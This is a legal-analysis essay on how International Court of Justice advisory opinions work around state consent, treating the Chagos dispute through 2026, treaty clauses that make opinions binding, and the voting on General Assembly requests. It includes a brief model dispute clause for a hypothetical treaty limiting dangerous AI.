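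Mauritius's premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, offered a 99-year lease instead. According to the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), which quotes British records of the talks, the British government told him that the Americans would not accept a lease. On 22 September 1965 an official advised Prime Minister Harold Wilson that the aim of his meeting with Ramgoolam the next day was "to frighten him with hope", meaning the hope of independence and the fear of missing it if he was not "sensible" about the islands. Ramgoolam agreed to the separation in principle. In return the United Kingdom promised, among other things, up to £3 million and the return of the islands if the military facilities were no longer needed. Mauritius became independent in 1968 without the islands.

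Between 1967 and 1973 the United Kingdom removed the inhabitants, known as Chagossians, or stopped them from coming back. ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos Islands* (2026) puts their number at up to 2,000. In 1983 and 1984, 1,344 islanders shared about £4 million in British money, but first they had to sign a form, written in English with no Creole translation, giving up their right to return. The United States built its base under a 1966 agreement with the United Kingdom that now runs until 2036. About 2,500 people work there, most of them American, and US forces have used it in wars from Vietnam to Afghanistan.

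### Why Mauritius could not sue

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2019) lists Mauritius's attempts to get a ruling on sovereignty. In 2001 Mauritius proposed that the two states take the dispute to the Court together, and the United Kingdom declined. Mauritius could not sue on its own because the British declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes with other Commonwealth countries. In 2004 Mauritius indicated it would leave the Commonwealth to get round this. The United Kingdom then amended its declaration to exclude disputes with former members as well.

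Mauritius next tried to use treaty clauses that let states bring disputes. In 2011 it proposed negotiations under the convention against racial discrimination, a necessary step before it could sue under that treaty, but the United Kingdom replied that the two countries had no dispute over racial discrimination. Mauritius had already begun an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, over a marine protected area the United Kingdom had declared around the islands. In March 2015 the arbitrators ruled that the protected area breached the convention and that the 1965 promise to return the islands was legally binding. But they held that they had no jurisdiction over the sovereignty dispute, because it did not concern the convention.

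The Chagos case is the clearest test of whether an advisory opinion can get round state consent. The United Kingdom had refused several proposals to go to court over 16 years and had rewritten its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction so that Mauritius could not sue it, whereas in the Western Sahara case Spain had only left one such proposal unanswered.

### From sovereignty to decolonisation

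The Assembly asked two questions, neither of which mentions sovereignty. The first was whether the decolonisation of Mauritius was "lawfully completed" in 1968, after the islands had been separated from it. The second was what legal consequences followed from the United Kingdom's continued administration of the islands.

Objecting states said the real dispute was a territorial one between two states. The Court accepted the test from the Western Sahara case, that it would have a compelling reason to decline if answering circumvented the principle of consent. But it held that the Assembly wanted help with its own work on decolonisation, and that the issues were "inseparable" from that subject. It added that giving its view on legal points the two governments disagreed about did not in itself mean it was dealing with a bilateral dispute. The judges voted twelve to two to answer.

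To answer the first question, the Court had to establish that self-determination was already customary law when the United Kingdom separated the islands. It relied heavily on the General Assembly's 1960 declaration on colonial independence, which passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including the United Kingdom's. In the nuclear weapons case, the Assembly's resolutions had failed to prove a custom because they met substantial opposition. In the Chagos case, no state had contested the right itself, and after many territories became independent in 1960, 28 more did so during the rest of the decade.

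The Court held that the right to self-determination belongs to the people of a whole colony, so the colonial power may not detach part of it without their free and genuine consent. Ramgoolam's agreement did not meet that standard, because he and his ministers were under the authority of the government asking for the islands. By thirteen votes to one, the Court found that the decolonisation of Mauritius had not been lawful, that the United Kingdom must end its administration "as rapidly as possible", and that all UN members must cooperate to complete the process.

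### Judge Donoghue's dissent

Joan Donoghue of the United States cast the only vote against those findings, and her disagreement was entirely about consent. She agreed that the Court had jurisdiction, rejected the other objections, and thought the treatment of the Chagossians cried out for a judicial ruling.

She showed from Mauritius's own documents that the request was about sovereignty. In a paper circulated before the vote, Mauritius said that completing decolonisation would enable it "to exercise its full sovereignty" over the islands. It told the judges that their finding on decolonisation would fully settle the sovereignty question. The Court had answered the Western Sahara request in 1975 partly because its opinion would not affect Spain's present rights there, but this time it said the United Kingdom had to end its administration of the islands.

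Donoghue also attacked the majority's main argument, writing that any bilateral dispute with enough votes in the Assembly could be described as part of some broader subject, so the limit would never apply. She would have confined the opinion to the law of self-determination in the 1960s, which would have guided the Assembly without deciding who owned the islands.

The majority's best answer is that the Assembly was already involved in December 1965, weeks after the separation, when it asked the United Kingdom not to dismember Mauritius. Mauritius was then a colony, so it could not be party to a dispute between states. But some participants pointed out that the Assembly had not been actively engaged with Mauritius's decolonisation since 1968. Judge Tomka, who voted with the majority on the substance, opposed answering the request for a related reason. Judge Kirill Gevorgian of Russia voted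 to answer it, but in a declaration published with the opinion (International Court of Justice, 2019), he objected to the finding that the United Kingdom was internationally responsible for a wrongful act, which he thought belonged in a lawsuit.

Donoghue was right about the effect of the opinion, which decided most of a dispute between two states. The majority may still have been right to give it, since decolonisation is one of the Assembly's oldest responsibilities, but it could have admitted that effect.

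### Why the base did not stop the Court

Although the United Kingdom had separated the islands to provide a base, the Court hardly mentioned defence in its legal reasoning. It discussed four reasons for declining to answer: disputed facts, the opinion's usefulness to the Assembly, the 2015 arbitration and the lack of consent. Military security was not among them, and Donoghue did not rely on it either.

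The judges also needed no secret information. The Chagos questions were mainly about how the United Kingdom had obtained the islands in the 1960s, and the proof was in declassified British files. In the case about Israel's wall, by contrast, the Israeli government held security evidence that the Court lacked.

Defence came up only when the Court turned to the consequences. One participant argued that the United Kingdom's only duty was to return the islands once it no longer needed them for defence. The Court recorded this argument but did not allow for such a delay. It should have given its reason, which is easy to infer because the condition came from a bargain that the judges did not consider freely made.

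The Court did not say whether the base could stay. It quoted a 1966 resolution in which the Assembly had called military bases in colonial territories incompatible with the UN Charter, but drew no conclusion from it. Mauritius had already said that the base could continue. The opinion was therefore a greater threat to the British title to the islands than to American operations, which left room for a deal.

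### The Assembly's deadline and the Maldives case

On 22 May 2019 the Assembly adopted resolution 73/295 by 116 votes to 6, with 56 abstentions. The resolution demanded that the United Kingdom withdraw within six months and called on all states and international organisations to give effect to the opinion (McNally, 2024, *The Metamorphosis of Soft Law in Mauritius/Maldives*). It also declared the islands an integral part of Mauritius, which the Court had not done in its operative paragraph. The United Kingdom replied that the opinion was only advisory and that it had no doubt about its sovereignty, and it did not withdraw by the deadline.

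Mauritius then turned to the Maldives, which it could sue because both countries had accepted compulsory settlement by joining the law of the sea convention. The waters around the Chagos Islands overlap with those of the Maldives, and in June 2019 Mauritius started proceedings to fix the boundary, according to Fietta's *ITLOS rejects all preliminary objections in Mauritius v. Maldives*. The two states later moved the case to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

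The Maldives objected that the chamber could not draw a boundary without first deciding whether Mauritius owned the islands, and that it could not decide this without the United Kingdom. The objection relied on the Monetary Gold doctrine, which keeps a court from ruling on the rights of an absent state. The argument seemed strong, because the arbitrators had refused in 2015 to decide the same sovereignty dispute even with the United Kingdom present.

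On 28 January 2021 the chamber rejected the objection in ITLOS's *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary Between Mauritius and Maldives* (2021). It reasoned in steps:

- An advisory opinion does not bind anyone, but its findings carry no less authority than those in a judgment, because the Court reaches them with the same rigour.
- The Court had found the separation of the islands unlawful and British administration a continuing wrong, so a British claim to sovereignty contradicted those findings.
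- The Assembly's deadline had passed without a British withdrawal, which strengthened this conclusion.
- The British claim was now no more than an assertion. The United Kingdom was not an indispensable party, and the chamber could treat Mauritius as the coastal state.

In 2023 the chamber drew the boundary but awarded Mauritius nothing beyond 200 nautical miles, for geological reasons that Fietta's *ITLOS delimits maritime boundary in Mauritius v. Maldives* summarises.

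### Whether the chamber made the opinion binding

Counsel for the Maldives had called it spurious to argue that the opinion was a "judicial determination" binding the United Kingdom, according to the ITLOS transcript. The abstract of *The Legal Effect of ICJ Advisory Opinions Redefined?* (2021) describes the chamber's interpretation as "progressive".

Formally, the chamber did not make the opinion binding. Its judgment binds only Mauritius and the Maldives, which had both accepted its jurisdiction. Courts regularly adopt each other's reading of the law, and the chamber could have reached the same view of decolonisation itself if it had had the power to decide the matter.

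That last condition is the difficulty. The chamber said that the opinion had already resolved the sovereignty dispute, and so did not claim jurisdiction over a live one. But the Court had said that the Assembly "did not submit to the Court a bilateral dispute over sovereignty". The chamber could rely on the opinion in this way only if the Court had resolved the dispute, and in that case Donoghue was right that it had done so without British consent.

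A defender of both rulings can reply that sovereignty follows from the Court's findings. If the islands belonged to Mauritius in 1965 and the separation was unlawful, no other state has a good title, whatever question the Assembly asked. The logic is convincing, but Mauritius made the same argument to the Court, and Donoghue criticised the majority because sovereignty followed from its findings.

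The United Kingdom had no new duty after 2021, but it had lost the protection that an absent state normally has in lawsuits between other states, because of an opinion it had asked the Court not to give.

### What the two governments agreed

The United Kingdom opened talks with Mauritius in November 2022 and signed a treaty on 22 May 2025. Under the treaty, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026), Mauritius is sovereign over all the islands, including Diego Garcia. The other main terms are:

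- **Lease.** The United Kingdom keeps control of Diego Garcia for 99 years, and the two governments can agree to extend this.
- **Payments.** LBC's *Burnham wants progress on Chagos Islands deal by the end of year* gives £165 million a year for the first three years and £120 million from the fourth. Later payments rise with inflation.
- **Security.** Mauritius may not let other countries' forces onto the outer islands, and needs British agreement to build near Diego Garcia. The United Kingdom controls the radio spectrum the base uses.
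- **Resettlement.** Mauritius may resettle Chagossians on the other islands but not on Diego Garcia, and the United Kingdom pays £40 million into a fund for them.

Politicians have quoted very different totals for the cost of the agreement. The critics' figure of £35 billion adds up 99 years of payments without allowing for inflation. *What Next for the Chagos Islands?* (Frost, 2026) gives an average of £101 million a year in today's prices, or about £10 billion over the whole period. *Will the Chagos Deal Survive?* (E-International Relations, 2026) explains that the government's figure of £3.4 billion also discounts later payments because they are further off.

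The lease is very close to what Seewoosagur Ramgoolam had offered in 1965. His son Navin was prime minister of Mauritius when the two countries signed.

### Why the treaty is not in force

The treaty takes effect only when both governments confirm that they have completed their domestic procedures, and the United Kingdom needs a new law to complete its own. The House of Commons voted 318 to 174 in October 2025 to keep the clause ending British sovereignty. In January 2026 the House of Lords added amendments, including one for a referendum of Chagossians, but the Commons removed them.

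By then the main obstacle was US opposition. The US government had welcomed the treaty in May 2025, but in January 2026 President Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" and linked it to his demand for Greenland. In February a British minister told Parliament that ratification was on pause. A spokesperson denied this the same day but said the British government would not proceed without American support, according to Reuters' *Britain has not paused Chagos Island deal ratification after US criticism* (2026). In April the government shelved the bill, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended.

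There is also a legal argument that the new treaty needs American consent. In their 1966 agreement, the two governments wrote that the territory "shall remain under United Kingdom sovereignty". Frost says that they would have to exchange letters to amend this, and that the United States will not send its letter. E-International Relations replies that the agreement is only an exchange of notes, but this is a weak reply because states can bind themselves that way. The better reply, which Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) also makes, is that the purpose of the 1966 agreement was to secure the base, which the new treaty does. Still, the United Kingdom is unlikely to test this argument against its closest ally.

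Trump told the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in September 2026 that the treaty was "a terrible deal", and a minister confirmed that the government would rework it. Burnham has suggested borrowing from the settlement between the United States and Denmark over Greenland. On 4 November he and Navin Ramgoolam agreed only to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. Mauritian newspapers reported that Ramgoolam had warned the British in October that legal action would become inevitable without a quick settlement. Santos (2026), in *Chagos Islands Deal Review*, stresses that the treaty is under review but not legally dead. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose unless it has made clear that it will not ratify.

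### The Chagossians' objections

Chagossians disagree about the treaty. Olivier Bancoult, who spent two decades challenging the removals in British courts, supports it. Others object that two governments disposed of their homeland without asking them. On the day of the signing, two Chagossian women won a court order that delayed it for a few hours. In December 2025 the UN committee against racial discrimination urged both governments to suspend ratification.

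The Court's reasoning contributed to this problem. The Court gave the right of self-determination to the people of the whole colony, and so treated the Chagossians as part of the Mauritian people. It mentioned the resettlement of "Mauritian nationals, including those of Chagossian origin" only as a human rights issue for the Assembly to consider. Chagossians who hold British citizenship, or who do not want Mauritian rule, gained little from this reasoning.

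The Maritime Executive's *Chagos Climb-Down Calls for a New Plan* (2026) reports that a group of Chagossians led by Misley Mandarin was living on Île du Coin, an outer island, in April, and that attempts to evict them through the territory's own court had failed. The delay matters most to older people in Mauritius. Dominican Republic Post's *UK-Mauritius Chagos sovereignty deal stalls amid fears of further delays* (2026) describes mourners putting sand from the islands in the tomb of a man who had hoped to die there.

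### What moved the United Kingdom

The timing suggests that the opinion had a real but delayed effect. For decades the United Kingdom had offered to return the islands only when it no longer needed them, without setting a date. It kept this position for more than three years after the opinion, but opened talks less than two years after the ITLOS ruling. Its announcement of the talks referred to "relevant legal proceedings", which Policy Exchange, a think tank opposed to the treaty, takes to mean the opinion and that ruling. Frost, who thinks the United Kingdom is violating international law by staying, also attributes the negotiations to pressure from court decisions.

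In 2025 British ministers gave the legal risk to the base as their main reason for signing. They said Mauritius could sue under the law of the sea convention and win a binding judgment, which could disrupt supplies, flights and communications. The 2021 ruling makes such a lawsuit more plausible, because new arbitrators could treat sovereignty as settled, whereas earlier arbitrators declined to decide it.

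Critics think the government exaggerated. The Maritime Executive points out that the convention lets states exclude disputes about military activities. Policy Exchange's *The Chagos Debacle* argues that Mauritius would become a hostile state if it jammed the base's signals, and would face a response. The exemption would not cover fishing or conservation, on which the United Kingdom lost in 2015, so Mauritius could probably have brought some kind of case. But nobody has shown that a ruling would soon have closed the base. In 2026, although all these decisions had gone against it, the United Kingdom allowed American bombers to use Diego Garcia for limited operations against Iranian missile sites.

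The opinion, strengthened by the ITLOS ruling, best explains why a British government finally accepted an arrangement that its predecessors had rejected. American wishes explain the lease and the security terms, and the British government obtained Trump's backing before it signed. But the Americans already had the base under British rule and had not asked for a change, so their wishes do not explain why the United Kingdom gave up sovereignty. Mauritian diplomacy and African support also mattered, but Mauritius had sought the islands without success since 1980 and had been willing to lease them since 1965.

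After the opinion, Mauritius still needed the consent of other governments. The United Kingdom had to agree to the terms of the agreement, and in practice so did the United States, although it had no claim to the islands and the Court had made no finding about it.

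## Treaty clauses that make an advisory opinion binding

The United Kingdom could dismiss the Chagos opinion as merely advisory because it had never promised to follow it. In other fields, governments have made that promise in advance, through several treaties that require a state and an international organisation in a dispute to accept the Court's advisory opinion as decisive.

Treaty drafters needed these clauses because under Article 34 of the Court's Statute only states can be parties to a case, so the UN and a government that arrests its staff cannot sue each other there. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which protects the UN's property, officials and experts, provides another way to settle such disputes. If the UN and a member disagree about the convention, under section 30 "a request shall be made for an advisory opinion" on any legal question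 involved, and the "opinion given by the Court shall be accepted as decisive by the parties" (United Nations, 1946).

An advisory opinion's binding force comes from the convention, not from the Court. A state that ignores a decisive opinion breaches the convention, but the UN cannot take the matter to the Security Council, as a state that wins a case before the Court can if the loser does not comply.

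The promise is also hard to take back, because section 35 keeps the convention in force for each party until it leaves the UN or joins a revised version. A state cannot withdraw from the convention by giving notice, the way it can end a general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

### Mazilu: a reservation that did not stop the Court

In 1985 a UN sub-commission on discrimination and minorities asked one of its members, the Romanian Dumitru Mazilu, to write a report on human rights and youth. He did not come to Geneva to present it in 1987. According to the International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22* (1989), Romania said he had suffered a heart attack, but Mazilu wrote that the authorities were refusing him a travel permit and had pressed him to give up the report. When UN officials tried to reach him, a Romanian diplomat told them any inquiry in Bucharest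 would interfere in the country's internal affairs.

Romania had joined the 1946 convention with a reservation rejecting section 30. The UN's Economic and Social Council therefore left the section out of its request in May 1989 and relied only on Article 96 of the Charter. Romania argued that the request still fell under section 30 and that its reservation therefore deprived the Court of jurisdiction. The US government called this argument "untenable".

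The Court rejected Romania's argument and found no compelling reason to decline to give an opinion. It advised unanimously that Mazilu was still a special rapporteur and that section 22 of the convention, which protects experts on UN missions, applied to him. Experts can rely on that protection even against their own country, unless the country has made a valid reservation to section 22, according to the Court's overview of the case. Romania had objected to the convention's procedure for settling disputes but not to section 22.

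The reservation still meant that Romania did not have to accept the opinion as decisive. It is not known what its government would have done, because the revolution began the day after the Court gave its opinion on 15 December 1989. By the end of the month, Mazilu was a vice-president of the body that had taken power.

### Cumaraswamy: a state that was bound

The Economic and Social Council first used section 30 in 1998, in a dispute with Malaysia. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In 1995 a magazine quoted him on the conduct of litigation in Malaysia, and several plaintiffs then sued him there for defamation, claiming more than US$100 million in total. The UN Secretary-General declared that he had spoken in his official role and was immune, but the Malaysian courts let the cases continue.

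Malaysia had made no reservation to section 30. It wanted the Court to consider only whether the Secretary-General had exclusive authority to decide who was immune, but the Court replied that the Council chooses the wording of the question. The organisation can therefore write the question even in a proceeding that will bind both sides.

In April 1999 the Court found, by fourteen votes to one, that Cumaraswamy was immune. It also found that the government should have told its courts about the Secretary-General's decision and the courts should have dealt with immunity at the outset. The Court added that its role remained advisory and that any binding effect came from the parties' separate agreement.

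Malaysia complied, but slowly. The High Court in Kuala Lumpur applied the opinion in July 2000 and struck out one of the suits. This is the only opinion obtained under section 30 that tests the clause, and Malaysia gave up little by obeying it, so it is weak evidence of what a government would do in a dispute about its weapons.

### The PLO mission: an opinion about a duty to arbitrate

Under the UN's 1947 Headquarters Agreement with the United States, by contrast, an advisory opinion informs a binding decision but is not itself binding. Three arbitrators make the final decision in a dispute that negotiation has not settled. During the arbitration, either side may ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, which the arbitrators must take into account.

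In December 1987 the US Congress made it illegal for the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to keep an office in the country, which threatened its observer mission to the UN in New York. The Secretary-General called for arbitration, but the United States did not appoint an arbitrator. In March 1988 the General Assembly asked the Court whether the United States had to arbitrate. Less than two months later, the Court unanimously answered that it did. The opinion was not binding because the Assembly had requested it under the Charter. It could not use the procedure in the UN Headquarters Agreement, which required arbitration to have begun.

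The United States still did not arbitrate. In June a federal judge in New York refused to close the mission, because he found that Congress had not clearly meant to override the Headquarters Agreement. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open, as the UN wanted. As in the Peace Treaties case of 1950, the International Court had confirmed a duty to arbitrate, but the arbitrators never met.

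### The right to strike, May 2026

The most recent test of such a clause involved the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote. Article 37 of its Constitution, which dates from the Treaty of Versailles, provides that any question about the meaning of an ILO convention "shall be referred for decision" to the Court.

Employers and workers had disagreed for years about whether the 1948 convention on freedom of association (Convention No. 87) protects the right to strike, which it does not mention. According to the International Labour Office's *Introductory Note* (2023), the workers' group asked for a referral to the Court in July 2023. The employers wanted the ILO to negotiate a new standard instead. The Governing Body, the ILO's executive, voted for the referral that November by 33 to 21, with 2 abstentions. It has 28 government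 members and 14 each from employers and workers. If employers and workers voted as blocs, governments backed the referral by 19 to 7.

In the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), one participant argued that the Court should not decide a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. The judges replied that the two sides had already tried at length to settle the dispute, and that the ILO's Governing Body had used an option in the ILO constitution. They agreed unanimously to give an opinion.

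The Court held hearings in October 2025. On 21 May 2026 it found, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. It reasoned that workers' organisations may organise their "activities", and that a strike can be such an activity. A significant majority of the states parties had accepted this reading. Because a number of others had challenged it, the Court did not treat the states' practice as an agreement on the treaty's meaning, and used it only to confirm a conclusion it had already reached. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but questions the reasoning.

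Lawyers can describe this opinion as binding or as non-binding. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026), called it not legally binding. But the Governing Body had stressed in its resolution that any referral under Article 37 is "for decision", and the Office, the ILO's secretariat, sent the Court a note on the "binding legal effect" of advisory opinions. The operative paragraph answers the question put to the Court but does not settle whether that answer is binding.

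The ILO's position is the stronger one within the organisation, because the words "for decision" would mean little if members could disregard the answer. But unlike section 30, Article 37 does not specify who must accept the decision. An ILO member that has not joined Convention No. 87, such as the United States, also has no duties under it, however the Court interprets it. The convention has 158 parties.

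The Court made no finding on the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right to strike, so governments can still argue about which strikes they may restrict. *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), a commentary published by Wolters Kluwer, calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion. The ILO's Governing Body was due to consider the opinion in November 2026, according to the Third World Network.

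ILO members can also change a rule after the Court has interpreted it. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice advised that an ILO convention's ban on night work for women covered those in supervisory posts. Two years later the ILO revised the convention to exempt women in management.

### Other clauses, and the gap in arms control

Most clauses that make an opinion binding deal with the running of international organisations:

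| Treaty or statute | Subject | Effect of the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 convention on the specialised agencies | Immunities of bodies such as the WHO | Decisive for the agency and the state |
| 1959 agreement on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Immunities of the agency and its inspectors | Decisive for the agency and the state |
| 1986 Vienna Convention on treaties involving international organisations, Article 66 | Whether a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart | Decisive for all parties to the dispute, but by 2025 the convention still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force |
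| Statute of the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, former Article XII | Challenges to judgments in staff disputes | Binding, until the ILO repealed the article in 2016 |

No major arms control treaty appears to make advisory opinions on its central duties binding. The IAEA's Statute, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty let their governing bodies seek advisory opinions if the General Assembly authorises them, but none obliges a state to accept the opinion. If a government arrested an IAEA inspector, the agency could get a binding opinion on the inspector's immunity, but not, under the Statute, on whether the government had hidden nuclear material.

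Drafters chose arbitration for some of these disputes. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement with NPT members, either the state or the agency can take a dispute about the agreement to arbitrators, whose decision binds both. But the agreement excludes disputes over a finding by the agency's board that the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material. This is the finding most likely to lead to a crisis.

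### Who may ask

A treaty cannot by itself let a new body request advisory opinions, because the General Assembly can authorise only other UN organs and specialised agencies to do so. The ILO needed both a 1946 agreement with the UN, which made it a specialised agency and authorised its requests, and a 1949 resolution of its own conference, which let the Governing Body make them. The General Assembly has read Article 96 generously at least once, by authorising the IAEA, which is not formally a specialised agency.

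The founders of a new body can therefore seek the status of a specialised agency, ask the Assembly for authorisation on the IAEA's model, or have the Assembly make each request for them. The third option needs no special status, but a majority in the Assembly could refuse to send the question. The WHO's request on nuclear weapons failed because its constitution did not cover the subject, so whichever option the founders choose, they should list the subjects of likely disputes among the body's functions.

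A body that became a specialised agency would probably get one binding clause anyway. When the UN General Assembly adopted the 1947 convention, it recommended that the same rules govern the immunities of any agency founded later. The clause would protect the body's staff but would not settle disputes about its work.

### A clause for an agreement on dangerous AI

Suppose that governments agreed to limit dangerous AI, meaning systems that could cause mass harm through misuse or by escaping the control of those who run them, and set up an agency to check compliance. The dispute clause might read:

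> 1. If the Agency and a party disagree about the meaning of Articles 3 to 8 and have not settled the matter within 90 days, either may require the Agency's Council to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice.
> 2. If the two sides cannot agree on the question, the Council shall send the Court both versions.
> 3. The Agency and the party concerned shall accept the opinion as decisive.
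> 4. If the Court gives no opinion, either side may take the question to arbitration.

Without the word "require", a powerful member with allies on the Council could block a request by winning a vote. Sending both versions of the question addresses the complaint Malaysia made in 1998. The arbitration paragraph applies if the General Assembly never authorises the Council to request an opinion, and the 1986 Vienna Convention has a similar fallback.

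The clause covers questions about what the agreement means, such as whether a duty to report large training runs applies to a run spread over several countries. It does not cover whether a government secretly carried out such a run. The agency's inspectors are better placed than the Court to establish that, since no government has to give evidence in an advisory proceeding. The drawback, as in the IAEA's agreements, is that the most serious accusations would stay outside the clause.

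If the clause requires only the agency and one state to accept the Court's answer, another party could later insist on a different reading. The drafters could extend the duty to all parties, which would give the treaty one meaning, but every party should then have a chance to be heard. The Court already invites the parties to a treaty to send written statements when it interprets that treaty, and in the right-to-strike case it also invited six employers', workers' and cooperative organisations. Disputes between two states need a separate clause providing for ordinary lawsuits.

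### Where consent comes back

Every state bound by such a clause agreed to it by joining the treaty, so consent comes before any dispute. The advantage is that a government may accept a general rule before it knows which dispute will arise, and then cannot refuse when the dispute goes against it, as happened with Malaysia.

Some governments refuse such clauses at the outset. China and Russia both have reservations to section 30, although the convention concerns only the UN's immunities. One state's reservation, reproduced in a United Nations legal publication, requires the consent of all parties to a dispute in every case and rejects the duty to accept the opinion as decisive. States that will not accept a binding opinion on a UN official's immunity are unlikely to accept one on their most advanced AI systems.

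An AI agreement could forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles. But under that convention, disputes between its parties go to the Court only if both agree, so states gave up little by accepting the ban. A ban on reservations to a binding clause might keep the most important governments out of the agreement. An optional protocol would let willing states accept the clause without delaying the rest of the agreement, but the states most likely to have a serious dispute would probably not sign it.

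A state could not prevent an opinion by staying outside the protocol. After the Mazilu case, an authorised body can request an opinion on a treaty under Article 96 even if the state has rejected the treaty's dispute clause. The state would be free to disregard the opinion, as Romania was, but other governments and courts could rely on it.

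## Who voted for the requests, and why

Unless a treaty clause entitles someone to an advisory opinion, governments that want one usually have to win a vote in the General Assembly. All seven requests below passed, six of them by recorded vote. In five of those six votes, fewer than half of the UN's members voted in favour.

| Request | Date | Resolution | Main sponsor | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of all members in favour |
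|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 15 December 1994 | 49/75 K | Non-Aligned Movement, led by Indonesia | 78 | 43 | 38 | 42% |
| Israel's wall | 8 December 2003 | ES-10/14 | Palestinian delegation and Arab states | 90 | 8 | 74 | 47% |
| Kosovo | 8 October 2008 | 63/3 | Serbia | 77 | 6 | 74 | 40% |
| Chagos Islands | 22 June 2017 | 71/292 | African Group, for Mauritius | 94 | 15 | 65 | 49% |
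| Israel's occupation | 30 December 2022 | 77/247 | Palestinian delegation and supporters | 87 | 26 | 53 | 45% |
| Climate change | 29 March 2023 | 77/276 | Vanuatu, with over 130 supporting states | No vote | No vote | No vote | – |
| Israel and the UN | 19 December 2024 | 79/232 | Norway | 137 | 12 | 22 | 71% |

The 1994 and 2017 figures come from the UN General Assembly's voting records, *Request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice* (1994) and *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2017), which also list how each member voted. The United States is the only state that voted against all six requests.

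### Why 78 votes were enough

Under Article 18 of the Charter, the Assembly decides by a majority of the members "present and voting". Only votes for and against count under its rules of procedure, so an abstention has the same effect as an absence.

The minutes of the UN General Assembly (1994) show that, on the afternoon of the vote on the nuclear weapons request, most participating members abstained on two Iraqi amendments to a resolution on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Assembly rejected the first by 32 votes to 31, with 87 abstentions, and adopted the second by 37 to 31, with 84 abstentions.

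In the nuclear vote, 78 members voted in favour and 43 against. Abstentions did not count, so the request had 64.5 per cent of the votes counted. Another 38 members abstained, and 26 of the 185, including China, did not vote.

The request received 78 of the 121 votes cast for or against. It would have failed if it had needed the two-thirds majority that Article 18 requires for "important questions", which would have been 81 votes. If four opponents had abstained, though, it would have passed even under that rule, because 78 is exactly two-thirds of 117. Recommendations on international peace and security count as important questions, but a request for an opinion is not a recommendation. France, which led the opposition on the floor, did not ask for a two-thirds vote. Such a motion would probably have failed, because the Assembly can decide by simple majority whether to add a category of important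 questions, and France's other procedural moves that day failed.

The other five requests that went to a vote each got more than three-quarters of the votes cast, so a two-thirds rule would not have stopped them.

### How sponsors built a majority

Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, had the most effective bloc behind it. Congo introduced the Chagos text for the African Group, and Venezuela and Angola spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement and the Southern African Development Community, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Seeking International Court’s Advisory Opinion*. Fifty of Africa's 54 members voted for the text, supplying more than half of the 94 votes in favour, and the other four did not vote.

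African states were more divided over the nuclear weapons request. Only 22 of the 53 voted for it, while seven voted against, nine abstained and 15 did not vote. Nearly all 53 belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers had decided in Cairo in June 1994 to go ahead with the request and had confirmed this in New York in October. The subject probably explains much of the difference. African governments share the cause of ending colonial rule, but supporting the nuclear request meant confronting three Western powers over weapons that most of them had no direct dispute about.

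States outside the sponsoring blocs also voted for the requests. New Zealand, which had refused to sponsor a nuclear request in 1989, voted for one in 1994. India and Pakistan voted for it too, less than four years before both tested nuclear weapons. In 2017 India said it shared the security concerns about the Indian Ocean but put decolonisation first. El Salvador, which said it had no large army or nuclear weapons, told the Assembly: "It is international law that protects us." Small states have reason to support the Court's authority even when the dispute is far away.

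A government with a grievance can do much of this work itself, as Serbia and Mauritius did. No single state was the aggrieved party over nuclear weapons or climate change, and private campaigners did much of the early work on both requests. The World Court Project campaigned for the nuclear weapons request, and Pacific law students came up with the idea for the climate request, which Vanuatu took up.

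Sponsors can also write a question that opponents find hard to vote against. Serbia left recognition out of its text, and its foreign minister told the UN General Assembly (2008) that a vote against would deny every country the right to go to the Court. This was awkward for governments that had recognised Kosovo but wanted to support the Court. Britain abstained, and Turkey did not vote, out of respect for the Court. Most EU members abstained, while Spain, Greece, Romania, Slovakia and Cyprus, none of which had recognised Kosovo, voted in favour. Serbia's request thus passed with only six votes against, although the share of members voting for it was the smallest in the table.

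Two requests about Israel suggest that support depends partly on the question. The 2022 request, on the legality of the whole occupation, got 87 votes in favour. Norway's request two years later, on Israel's duties towards the UN and other providers of aid, got 137. The war in Gaza had also changed many governments' views by then, so the narrower question does not explain the whole increase.

The sponsors of the nuclear request made fewer concessions. They kept the word "urgently" although France wanted to delete it, and 43 states voted against their text, the most in the table.

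### How opponents tried to stop them

Opponents can most reliably defeat a request by keeping it from reaching a vote. The nuclear powers did this in 1993 by pressing the Non-Aligned Movement to defer its first text. The table lists only requests that reached a vote, so it understates what opponents can achieve.

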